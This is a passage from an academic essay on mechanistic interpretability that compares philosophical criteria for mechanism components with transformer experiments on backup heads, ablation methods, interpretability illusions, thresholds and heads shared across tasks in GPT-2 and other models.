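Path patching can measure a head's direct effect, which solves the problem for the main head because nothing can compensate. This measurement can't detect a dormant backup head, which has no direct effect until something else fails, or heads that work entirely through other heads, such as the S-inhibition heads.

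Ablating several heads together can reveal backups. In Gong and colleagues' version of the indirect-object task, ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28. Ablating them along with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of ablating each head alone. The excess indicates redundancy, because if the heads contributed independently, ablating them together would do no more damage than that sum.

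Heads can have a joint effect without backing each other up. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of heads whose removal pushes a model's narrative into a target class. In 50 of these sets, no head had the required effect alone, but the search built a set only when no single head was enough. Many small, independent contributions could produce the same result.

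Redundancy can also disappear during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined two heads in the small model Pythia-14M that attend to words that clarify an ambiguous word. Early in training, ablating both heads did much more harm than ablating either alone. By the end, ablating one of them did nearly as much harm as ablating both.

### Conditional ablation

Testing every combination of heads is impossible even in GPT-2 small, so Gong and colleagues start from a set S of known components and look for heads that become more important once S is gone. Their score for a head u is

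growth(u) = effect of ablating u after removing S − effect of ablating u in the intact model,

where "effect" is the size of the change in the model's whole output distribution. A head that is equally important in both conditions scores zero, and so does one that is irrelevant in both.

With the three name movers as S, this score ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model and 50% for chance. Removing other sets of three heads, which did similar damage at similar depths, gave only 40%, so the score wasn't just detecting heads that react to any disturbance. However, its average precision was 0.56, which roughly means that a researcher working down the ranking from the top would find almost as many other heads as documented backups.

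In a further experiment, Gong and colleagues tested whether the selected heads sustain the behaviour. They removed the name movers but fixed the selected heads' outputs at their values from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. The logit difference then fell sharply. The heads' growth in importance alone would not have shown that they sustain the behaviour, because a head can also become more important by doing more harm.

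Greedy conditional ablation doesn't require a known starting set. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, used it to find heads that copy a domain name or IP address from the prompt. At each step they added the head h with the largest value of

L(S ∪ {h}) − L(S),

where L(S) is the average fall in the log-probability of the right answer when every head in S outputs zero. They stopped when a new head added less than 5% of what the first had added, or after ten heads. This can credit a head whose importance emerges only when others are missing. But they chose only from the 30 heads with the largest effects when ablated singly, so a fully dormant backup would probably never have been a candidate.

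Some circuits may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had identified in each of four models and searched the remaining connections again. The second search recovered almost nothing. The paper acknowledges that this search could have missed a backup spread over many connections, or one that a different search objective would reveal.

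### The verdicts on a main head and its backup

Under mutual manipulability, the name movers count as components because they respond to the prompt and ablating them has some effect on the answer. The criterion doesn't set a minimum effect, so a 5% drop is enough.

The four backups that already behave like name movers respond to which name is repeated. If some change to their output alters the answer, they pass both tests in the intact model, even though ablating them does little. A backup that is inactive on every prompt fails the top-down test, and its status is undecided, like that of h2.

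Whether MIE can classify the name movers as components depends on how we describe the output. Ablating them changes the logit difference but usually leaves "Mary" with the higher logit. If the output is which name has the higher logit, the name movers fail the inhibition test, as a single kidney does, and MIE doesn't determine whether they are components. Holding the backups at their normal outputs removes this obstacle. MIE also doesn't determine whether the backups are components, since ablating one changes little while the name movers work.

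Baumgartner and Casini hold that both kidneys count as components under NDC, though perhaps as members of different minimal sets. The same reasoning covers two heads that normally share a task. It less clearly covers an idle backup head, because both kidneys normally work. As with h2, the answer depends on whether an experimenter's changes to a damaged network count as causes of the phenomenon.

| View | Name mover | Backup that responds to the prompt | Idle backup |
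|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual manipulability | Relevant | Relevant, if some change to it alters the answer | Undecided |
| MIE | No verdict if repair hides the loss | No verdict | No verdict |
| NDC | Constituent | Constituent, like a kidney | Depends on whether damage counts |
| Circuit for normal operation | Included | Included if it carries part of the effect | Left out |
| Circuit that also covers damage | Included | Included | Included |

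McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that normally produces an answer is responsible for it, or the layers that compensate when that layer is ablated. They suggest using the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causation to decide. The theory lets us hold other variables at the values they actually had. If we hold the backups at their outputs from the intact run and ablate the name movers, the model does worse, so the name movers were responsible for the answer in that run. The backups become responsible for the answer once the name movers are ablated.

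### Choosing between normal and damaged operation

Circuit researchers therefore have to decide whether to explain only the intact network or also how it behaves after ablation. An explanation of why GPT-2 answered "Mary" can correctly omit a backup head that was idle, but anyone trying to prevent that answer has to account for the backups, because ablating the three name movers would leave most of the behaviour in place. On the usual tests, a circuit without backups can score well on faithfulness but does badly on completeness.

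The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because these experiments study a narrow phenomenon. Rushing and Nanda observed backup name movers copying names on ordinary text, with nothing ablated. A backup head may be inactive on Wang and colleagues' 15 templates and still belong to the mechanism GPT-2 uses to complete sentences with names in general.

Researchers could test this by collecting natural sentences that call for a name, selecting those on which the three name movers write little in the direction of the right name, and ablating the backups on them, with random heads from the same layers as a control. If accuracy falls much further than in the control, the backups contribute in normal operation, and there is a reason to include them under every view in the table. If it doesn't, and the backups also contribute nothing on the remaining sentences, their only known role is in a damaged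 network. Whether to include them would then depend on whether the explanation is meant to cover damage, which further ablations can't determine.

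## Artificial activations and the matching condition

In the toy network, h2 and h4 could each switch the output on, but only when an experimenter gave them values they never take in the intact network. Craver's 2007 criterion counts such effects because it requires only that some change to the part change the whole. MIE's Matching condition rules them out by requiring the activity an experimenter produces in a part to resemble the activity recorded while the whole is working. Ablating, patching or stimulating a component replaces its own value with another, so this disagreement affects almost every experiment on a network.

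### What replaces a component's output

Mechanistic Validity argues that each way of ablating a component suits a different question, so a claim such as "this head is necessary" should name the ablation method used to test it.

| Ablation | Replacement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | What happens if the component contributes nothing at all? |
| Mean | The component's average output over a set of prompts | What happens if it loses the information that varies between those prompts? |
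| Resample | The component's output on another prompt | What happens if it carries information about a different prompt? |

Replacing a component's output with zeros often gives later components an input unlike any they received during training. An average can also be artificial, because if a head writes one vector for singular subjects and the opposite vector for plural ones, its average output is a vector it never writes. Resampling always supplies a real output, but that output may conflict with the other heads' outputs.

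The choice of ablation method can decide which parts belong to a circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, examined a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program, so its workings were known. One of its connections carries only the position of each token. Zero ablation destroys this information and breaks the model, but resampling leaves it intact because the positions are the same in every input. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. Three automated search methods that relied on resampling had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but only because the reference circuit was based on zero ablation. All three were perfect when compared with a reference circuit based on resampling.

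For the indirect-object task, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the components that determine that a name should come next, and mean ablation for those who assume that a name comes next.

Scores on trained models also depend on the method. When Miller and colleagues tested the indirect-object circuit by ablating connections instead of whole heads, the median score was well over 100%, compared with the published 87%. Some other combinations of methods gave scores below 0%. Even with the method fixed, scores for the middle half of the prompts could span 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent.

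### Missing information and false information

Another of their examples shows why natural replacements can impair performance more than artificial ones. Pythia-2.8B can recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean ablation of the whole model reduced its accuracy to roughly 33%, the rate expected from guessing. Resampling activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport reduced it to 0%, because the replacement removed the right answer and supplied a wrong one.

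Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)),

where M(x) is the model's normal output on prompt x, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference. No other replacement chosen without regard to the prompt can do less damage on average. The damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from particular constants, and none of those is below the minimum.

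Li and Janson compared this optimal ablation with the usual methods for every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. They attribute the rest of the damage from the usual methods to spoofing. Resampling did worse than mean ablation here even though every resampled value is natural, so giving one component a natural value does not guarantee that the network is undisturbed.

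Optimal ablation also makes small circuits look better. When 1,000 connections were kept and the others ablated, the best circuit's loss with optimal ablation was 88% lower than with resampling, 62% lower than with averages, and 32% lower than with outputs from matched contrasting prompts.

Part of this advantage comes from the definition, since the method chooses the constant to limit damage. Mueller and colleagues start the search from the component's average and allow up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent, with no penalty for leaving the component's usual range. The search could therefore settle on a value that limits damage by switching on a backup. Optimal ablation gives a good estimate of how much the model depends on a component's information, but it doesn't satisfy Matching.

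### A patch that wakes a dormant pathway

Copying a whole component's output from a real prompt does give that component a natural value. But networks often spread one piece of information over many neurons, so researchers also patch along a "direction", a weighted combination of neurons that seems to carry it. If v is a direction of length 1, they change the activity h to

h + (p′ − p)v,

where p is the value of h along v, and p′ is the value along v on the other prompt. Everything at right angles to v stays the same.

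Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a patch can mislead. Their simplest example is a network with three units, here called a, b and c. Units a and c copy the input, b is always 0, and the output is 2b + c. Nothing reads a, so the input reaches the output only through c. Now patch along a direction that mixes a and b equally:

1. When the input is 1, the units (a, b, c) are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. When it is 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5.
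2. The direction is v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The value along it is 1/√2 in the first run and 5/√2 in the second, and the whole difference comes from a.
3. Patching from the second run into the first adds 2 to a and 2 to b, which gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5.

The patch works perfectly without changing c. It uses the difference in a between the two runs to change b, which affects the output but is dormant in normal runs. Patching a alone would not change the output, because a is disconnected from it. Patching b alone would not either, because b is 0 in both runs.

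This is awkward for the philosophers' criteria. The direction v passes both of Craver's tests, because the value along v changes with the input and changing that value changes the output. It also meets MIE's conditions if we check Matching only along v, where 1/√2 and 5/√2 both occur naturally. A defender of the criteria would have to say that an arbitrary mixture of units is not a genuine part, or check more than the patched value.

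Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. To find where the model represents which of the two names came first, they used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it has a chosen effect. They searched the MLP in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and the residual stream just after that layer. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference. A fall of 100% means that the model no longer preferred the right name, and a larger fall means that it preferred the wrong one.

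| Location | Patch along the learned direction | Same, without the direction's disconnected part | Patch the whole activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. The layer compresses 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activations have no effect downstream. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. There, "disconnected" means only that the three name movers' queries do not depend on that part of the direction.

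### The reply and what remains in dispute

Makelov and colleagues called the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information, and object that the test for illusions also classifies good explanations as illusions. In the three-unit network, c is the correct answer, but if we remove the part of its direction that cannot affect the output, patching along the rest moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, or 20% of the full effect.

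That calculation leaves the shortened direction at less than unit length. The procedure that Makelov and colleagues describe patches along the line the direction spans, which requires rescaling the direction to unit length first. With rescaling, the units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so c keeps its whole effect. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' claim that rescaling would make the loss worse. The misleading direction also keeps its whole effect, because with a single output both directions shrink to the same line. The example therefore shows that the test can miss bad directions, but not that it rejects good ones.

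Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about the size of the GPT-2 result. The MLP patch changed which name the model preferred on only 4.2% of prompts, which they read as a failure to find any structure. A large fall in the logit difference can leave the model's answer unchanged. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, but the model still prefers the right name. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that circuits often combine several modest contributions, so three components like this one could together reverse the answer.

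In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction learned this way will probably not work for any other fact.

The two groups agree on the algebra but disagree about whether the MLP plays a part. The MLP might contain two signals about the names that normally cancel, in which case the patch separated them and revealed real structure. Makelov and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out, but think it unlikely, partly because they found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. That is good evidence that the method can succeed where the layer has learned nothing relevant. The failure of the whole-layer patch is also evidence that the MLP doesn't carry the signal in normal runs.

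### Harmless and harmful departures

A simple requirement that an intervention leave the whole layer in a state that some real input produces would rule out both the mixed patch and the correct one. The mixed patch gives (3, 2, 1), which never occurs. The correct patch, which copies c from the second run, gives (1, 0, 5), which never occurs either because a and c are always equal on real inputs. This mismatch is harmless, since nothing uses a.

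*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), by Grant and colleagues, draws this distinction for interventions in general. Common techniques often push activity away from its natural distribution. The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation and "pernicious" if it produces the result by a route the model doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell the two apart.

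In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made the problem measurable by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before, and switching them off shows which interventions relied on them. They ran 1,405,500 interventions and tested which measures could identify successes that came through a planted pathway. They scored each measure by how often it ranked such a success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance.

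The obvious measure is the distance from the patched activity to the nearest natural activity at the same place. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", it scored between 0.21 and 0.46, and the wrong-mechanism successes were, if anything, closer to natural activity than the genuine ones. The measure did not score above 0.62 on any task.

Checking the intervention's effects on later neurons worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while holding every later MLP neuron within the range it shows on normal runs that give the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range. The three-unit example shows why it helps. The mixed patch makes b add 4 to the output, although b always adds 0 in normal runs. After the correct patch, each unit contributes an amount that it also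 contributes on some real input.

The scores are an upper bound, because this version of the pathways was designed to be detectable by such a check. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination of activations was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A variant that compares whole patterns of activity partly restored the scores but remained unreliable on some tasks.

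It is less clear how often the problem arises in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. The share was about 30% in one experiment on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, but Liu and Chen had barred that search from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. The risk is greatest with learned directions. When visible pathways were planted, 81–100% of distributed alignment search's successes on the pronoun task went through them.

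### Steering and overstimulation

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activity. A common recipe takes the difference between the average activity on two kinds of prompt, such as sentences about kings and sentences about queens, and adds a multiple of it:

h + α(μ₂ − μ₁).

When α is 1, the activity shifts by the typical difference between the two kinds. A researcher can set α to any number, and Liu and Chen tested values up to 5.

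Using a large α is like making a neuron fire so fast that it dies, which brushing the worm's head could never do. For example, the value along a direction might never exceed 1 on real prompts, while the answer changes only when the value is above 3. Prompts then affect the value, and raising the value far enough changes the answer, but no real prompt changes the answer through that value.

Mechanistic Validity recommends testing at least five strengths, and warns about effects that appear only at strengths that also damage unrelated abilities. Plotting the effect against α, with the natural range marked, would show any threshold. An effect outside that range shows what the network could do and is useful to someone who wants to control the model, but it is not evidence that the direction has this role in normal operation.

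### Making Matching exact

Craver and colleagues left Matching vague, but for a network a researcher can replace it with measurements:

1. Record the component on ordinary prompts that call for the behaviour, along with the later neurons, and set some of the recordings aside.
2. Require every value used in an intervention to lie within the recorded range, for example between the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles. Overlap is too weak, since a range from 0 to 100 overlaps with one from 0 to 1.
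3. Measure the distance from the component's whole altered output to the nearest recorded one, and compare it with the same distance for the recordings set aside. An unusually large distance calls for a closer look but doesn't settle the matter, given how poorly such distances performed.
4. Repeat the intervention with later neurons held within their normal ranges for the answer produced. If the effect disappears, it depended on activity that normal runs don't show.

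The fourth step also suppresses backups that were idle until the intervention switched them on, so a researcher studying self-repair should report results with and without it. The procedure can still allow unusual combinations of individually normal values. It gives Matching a definite criterion, but meeting that criterion does not prove that the signal took its normal route.

### Matching the prompts as well

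Values can match perfectly even when the experiments concern different situations, as in Baumgartner and Casini's counterexample with three contexts. In a language model, the contexts could be three sentence templates. If a researcher tested a head on 100 pairs of prompts from each template, using only natural values, the head could pass the inhibition test on one template, the excitation test on another and the activation test on the third without carrying the signal on any pair.

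Researchers should therefore run all the tests on the same pairs and report how many pairs pass every test, rather than a separate average for each. This matters in practice because a real circuit's scores can vary between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit scored consistently higher on prompts that mention the repeated name first, a difference that doesn't show up in a single average.

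Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, builds the same requirement into a statistical method. A patching score is an estimate of

θ = the average of Y(X, I),

where Y is a score between 0 and 1, X is a prompt or pair of prompts drawn from a stated distribution, and I is an intervention drawn from another stated distribution. Changing either distribution changes the claim. A head's score on one template with resampled values and its score on another template with zeros are estimates of two different quantities.

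Asiaee then asks how precisely a finite number of tests can estimate θ. If the researcher fixes the number in advance, a standard bound guarantees a margin of ε with probability 1 − δ after

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

tests. For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, that is 738 pairs of prompts. The guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good, which is how much of this work proceeds. Asiaee's simplest remedy is an interval that remains valid however often one looks, but after 738 pairs its margin is about 0.11. A version that adapts to the variability of the scores needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments. Applied to GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuits and to networks that classify handwritten digits, the method confirmed some high scores and showed that some apparent differences between methods were within the margin of error.

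For activation patching, Asiaee's score is the share of the normal behaviour that the patch restores, clipped to between 0 and 1. Clipping keeps the mathematics simple but hides scores below 0% or above 100%, such as those Miller and colleagues found. A researcher testing for components could instead let Y be 1 when a head passes every test on a pair, including the checks on its values, and 0 otherwise. The interval would then apply to the share of prompts on which the head meets the full criterion.

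## Shared heads and background conditions

Restricting experiments to natural values doesn't settle whether a part like h4, the constant in the toy network, belongs to the mechanism. Language models contain many parts like h4, along with heads that contribute to several behaviours. A criterion that included all of them would give nearly the same circuit for every behaviour.

### Why researchers use thresholds

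If anything on a causal path from input to output counts as a component, almost every part of a transformer is one. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, because each component feeds every later one. Any head can therefore affect the logits, and nearly all heads respond when the wording changes. The process reading of betweenness is stricter because it requires some change in the prompt to affect the answer through the head, but even a tiny effect is enough.

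Researchers therefore keep only the parts with the largest effects, and they have to decide how many. Khadka starts with the 3,000 connections with the highest estimated effects, then removes more using a learned procedure that keeps the circuit's predictions close to the full model's. For "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", where the correct next word is "he", this produced a circuit of 628 connections with a faithfulness score of 0.997. After a little extra training on this behaviour, it produced one of 390 connections with a score of 0.995. These scores don't justify drawing the mechanism's boundary at one size rather than the other.

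The cut-off also affects what kind of parts the circuit contains. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) scored the heads and MLP blocks of five models on each prompt and kept the highest-scoring ones. They counted a part as belonging to a task's circuit if it was kept on at least half of the prompts. For the indirect-object task in Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks made up 60% of the circuit when the cut-off was the top 1% on each prompt, but only 13% when it was the top 30%.

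A cut-off based on rank always selects something, even if no part matters much to the behaviour. A minimum effect size avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the measure, the prompts and the method of ablation. Neither threshold excludes background conditions, because a part that every behaviour needs may have the largest effect.

### Background conditions in a transformer

Craver excluded the heart, while Craver and colleagues included the bicycle bracket, even though experiments on the two give the same results. One possible difference is that the heart supports everything a person does, whereas the bracket supports pedalling in particular.

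To look for similar parts in a network, we can divide a component's output on prompt x into a fixed part and a part that varies:

o(x) = ō + (o(x) − ō),

where ō is the average output over the prompts. Zero ablation removes both terms. Mean ablation removes only the second, and patching replaces the second with its value on another prompt. If zero ablation does much more damage than mean ablation, the component may be supplying a standing condition, although the zeros may also have disturbed later components.

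The clearest case of a standing condition is a bias, a fixed vector that some layers add whatever the prompt. Patching can't detect a bias because it doesn't vary between prompts. It resembles the heart if many behaviours need it and the bracket if only one does. In most systems, researchers could also detect a standing condition from its natural variation because, as Baumgartner and Casini point out, two independent causes of an outcome become correlated among cases with the same outcome. A bias never varies in a trained network, so an experimenter has to change it to detect its effect.

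Normalisation, the rescaling that accounts for some self-repair, is a mixed case. In the Llama models, it converts each number xᵢ in the residual stream to

γᵢxᵢ / √(mean of x² + ε),

where γᵢ is a learned constant and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The constants γᵢ are standing conditions, like biases, but the divisor varies with the prompt. At the last step before the logits, a larger divisor shrinks every logit by the same factor. It changes the size of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" but not which name has the higher logit. If the phenomenon is the size of the preference, the divisor contributes to it. If the phenomenon is the choice of name, the divisor is a sterile effect, like blood flow. One of the two search methods that Li and Subramani used treats the divisor as constant when it estimates effects, which excludes its contribution by assumption rather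 than by experiment.

Some heads attend mostly to the first token. In Llama-3.2-3B, one head in layer 4 gives 76% of its attention at the last position to the marker that begins every text, and 10% to the body of the prompt. Nothing precedes the marker, so its vector is the same in every prompt, and so is what the head copies from it. But the head appeared in the circuits for all six tasks that Li and Subramani studied. Their method multiplies the difference between a part's outputs on two prompts by a gradient, so a head with a constant output would score zero. Some of this head's output must therefore vary with the prompt, and the varying portion could be a true component.

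Other heads attend to the first token only when they are idle. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, describe head 19.1 of GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2. On the indirect-object task, it attends to the repeated name and lowers that name's score. On a task about the colours of objects, it attends mostly to the first token. Because the head is a component in the first task but idle in the second, its average attention pattern is a poor guide to its role.

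Early MLP blocks can be components of a computation, though they are easy to mistake for background conditions because removing them can damage many behaviours. When GPT-2 Medium completes "The capital of France is", the heads that extract the capital depend on what early blocks, especially the first, output at the word "France". Merullo and colleagues found this by patching between prompts about different countries. These blocks are components of this computation because they carry information about the country to the answer.

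### Three controls for selectivity

The simplest control is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen parts, which shows whether any damage of that extent would have the same effect. In GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues blocked three heads from attending to the question about an object's colour, and accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as guessing among the three colours. When they blocked three random heads from the same layers instead, accuracy was 49.9%.

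The random set should resemble the original one. *Start Making Sense(s)* compares the heads that attend to clarifying words with other heads in the same layer. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) spreads its ablations over layers and types of component, so that damage to one critical layer can't explain the result. But even comparison with a well-matched random set can't distinguish a part that every task needs from one specific to the task, since removing either will do more harm than removing random parts.

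Double dissociation, a method from neuropsychology, addresses this problem. If removing circuit A impairs task X but not task Y, and removing circuit B impairs Y but not X, neither circuit is merely a resource that both tasks need. Mechanistic Validity recommends extending the test to a grid with a row for each circuit and a column for each task. If the circuits are specific, the effects of removal are large on the diagonal, where each circuit is paired with its own task, and small elsewhere. A row of large effects indicates a shared resource.

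Many experiments provide only half of a double dissociation. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports that removing heads that detect repetition lowered a model's accuracy on a task, but harmed its representation of the relevant concept less than removing random heads did. The repetition heads are therefore not a general bottleneck. Showing that there are two separate mechanisms would also require an ablation that harmed the representation but spared accuracy.

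A researcher can also use control tasks that differ from the target in one respect. Kadir and colleagues used three in their search for heads that copy a domain name or IP address from a record. One control used the same record but asked for the website's category, another used it but asked what "IP" stands for, and a third asked an arithmetic question without the record. They kept a head h only if

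Δ_target(h) − ⅓(Δ_category(h) + Δ_meaning(h) + Δ_arithmetic(h)) > 0,

where Δ is the fall in the log-probability of the right answer when the head outputs zero. After this and further filters, between one and nine heads remained in each of five models, out of 128 to 1,152.

Averaging the controls makes this test lenient. If removing a head lowers performance by 1 on the target, 2 on the category question and 0 on the other two controls, the head scores 1 − ⅔ = ⅓. It passes even though it matters more to a control than to the target. The selected heads also helped the models retrieve other details from network records, such as hardware addresses, so they may serve retrieval more generally, even though they are selective compared with the three controls.

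### Circuits that pass one control and fail another

Li and Subramani used both random sets and a comparison between tasks. Their six tasks included adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, the indirect-object task and science questions. They searched for circuits with EAP-IG, which estimates the effects of patching from gradients, and RelP, which assigns credit to the parts by a different rule. The table gives averages over the tasks and models.

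| Parts | Method | Extra loss compared with a random set, as a share of intact accuracy | Loss from a task's own circuit minus loss from other tasks' circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 56% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 11% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 49% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 50% | 26.8 points |

The first row shows why comparing a circuit with a random set is not enough. Removing these circuits hurt performance far more than removing random parts, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit. The gap was similar under mean ablation, at 1.6 points, so the fixed parts of the outputs don't explain the result.

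The size of the circuits may explain some of this. The addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Removing nearly all of a model's MLP blocks would probably ruin performance on any task, whether or not smaller parts of them are specialised. Only two blocks lie outside the circuit, too few for a matched random set. When Li and Subramani separated the parts unique to one circuit from the shared ones, addition did show specialisation. Removing its unique parts eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the unique parts harmed other tasks about as much as their own.

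Neurons were more specific, but fewer of them recurred from prompt to prompt. The indirect-object task was an exception, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same in Gemma 2 2B using sparse features, which are patterns of activity, instead of neurons. Removing the 256 features that recurred on at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, while removing each prompt's own most important features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that the features that select the name differ between prompts. A rule that keeps only recurring parts can therefore keep the background and discard the parts that determine the answer.

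### Heads that serve several tasks

Merullo and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of two circuits, one for the indirect-object task and one for a colour task. The colour task lists objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. Both tasks require the model to copy one of several words from the text. With a cut-off at the top 2% of heads, the two circuits contained 32 distinct heads and shared 25 of them. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover appeared only in the indirect-object circuit, and three heads that gather information from the question appeared only in the colour circuit. The circuits for two less similar tasks, choosing a later year and naming a capital, shared only 17% to 25% of their components with these two.

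GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. When researchers made the three inhibition heads and the negative mover attend to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect-object circuit, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The heads that copy colours then attended less to the wrong ones. This shows that the heads can work together on another task, but not that they normally do, because the researchers supplied an attention pattern that the model had not produced itself.

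Counting shared heads can understate how much two tasks have in common. In GPT-2 XL, two tasks shared none of their ten most important heads, yet at least five of the indirect-object heads performed the same function in both. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), which studies how models reuse material from the prompt, also found different heads for different relations between words, but its searches repeatedly recovered a component that worked across relations.

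A count of shared heads can also overstate the similarity. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* compared sets of heads whose removal produced the same language deficit on two tasks, one about Cinderella and one about a sandwich. Most pairs of sets shared more heads than expected by chance. But in all seven pairs that shared any heads, removing only the shared heads did not produce the deficit on either task. Shared heads may also reflect the answer format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found partial reuse between two tasks with yes-or-no answers, and acknowledges that the heads might process the answer rather than the evidence.

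A head that matters to two tasks may do different things in each. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) found that one head in Gemma 4 31B had the largest effect on both copying and binary addition, though the most important heads varied between trained versions. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that a reused head often produces distinct outputs for different tasks. But when two styles of prompt called for the same task, 73% of the heads that represented the task were common to both, and their outputs matched. In Craver's terms, one head can have two activities, each relevant to a different behaviour.

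### Whether a component must be specific

Mechanistic Validity treats specificity as necessary for claiming that a part implements a behaviour rather than merely supporting it. In its example, cutting a factory's power line stops production, but the line is not part of any particular manufacturing process. The site argues that, for the same reason, a head that every task needs explains little about any one task.

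The example supports this view less than it seems to. Starting a machine increases the current in its power line, and cutting the line stops the machine, so the line passes both of Craver's tests. Only the parthood condition excludes it. The tests would not exclude a similar wire inside the machine, and it is far from obvious that they should.

Those who reject the requirement can point out that a shared part may still be a working part. Lungs supply air for both speech and breathing, and an account of speech that left them out would be incomplete. Craver's 2007 statement of the criterion doesn't mention other behaviours. Li and Subramani also consider the possibility that models learn reusable operations, which may help them generalise, in which case the shared parts deserve study in their own right.

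Requiring specificity would have odd results for GPT-2 Medium. Of the 29 heads in its indirect-object circuit, only the three inhibition heads and the negative mover are absent from the colour circuit, so the requirement would remove the rest, including the heads that copy the right name to the output. Membership would also depend on which other tasks researchers had tried, so a head could stop being a component of one mechanism because someone found that it served another.

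It is therefore better to treat specificity as a further fact about a component than as a condition for belonging to the computation. Patching between closely matched prompts already excludes parts whose output doesn't vary between them, and keeps shared parts that carry the relevant difference. Tests on other tasks then show whether intervening on a component would have side effects, which someone who wants to suppress one behaviour needs to know even when the component's role in that behaviour is clear.

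Specificity might still help with standing conditions, since including only those that support one behaviour in particular would admit the bracket and exclude the heart. But h4 would then no longer belong to the toy network's mechanism if a second output came to depend on it, even though its contribution to the first output would be unchanged. Leaving out all standing conditions avoids this result but also excludes the bracket.

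## When several circuits or several kinds of part pass the test

More than one circuit may pass the same test. If a second circuit with different heads does equally well, both may be partial descriptions of one mechanism, or descriptions that match nothing the network does may be able to pass the test. The choice of parts raises a similar doubt, because researchers can divide the same activity into heads, neurons, or patterns that a second network has learned to pick out.

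### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) tested whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then searched for explanations using the two usual approaches in interpretability research.

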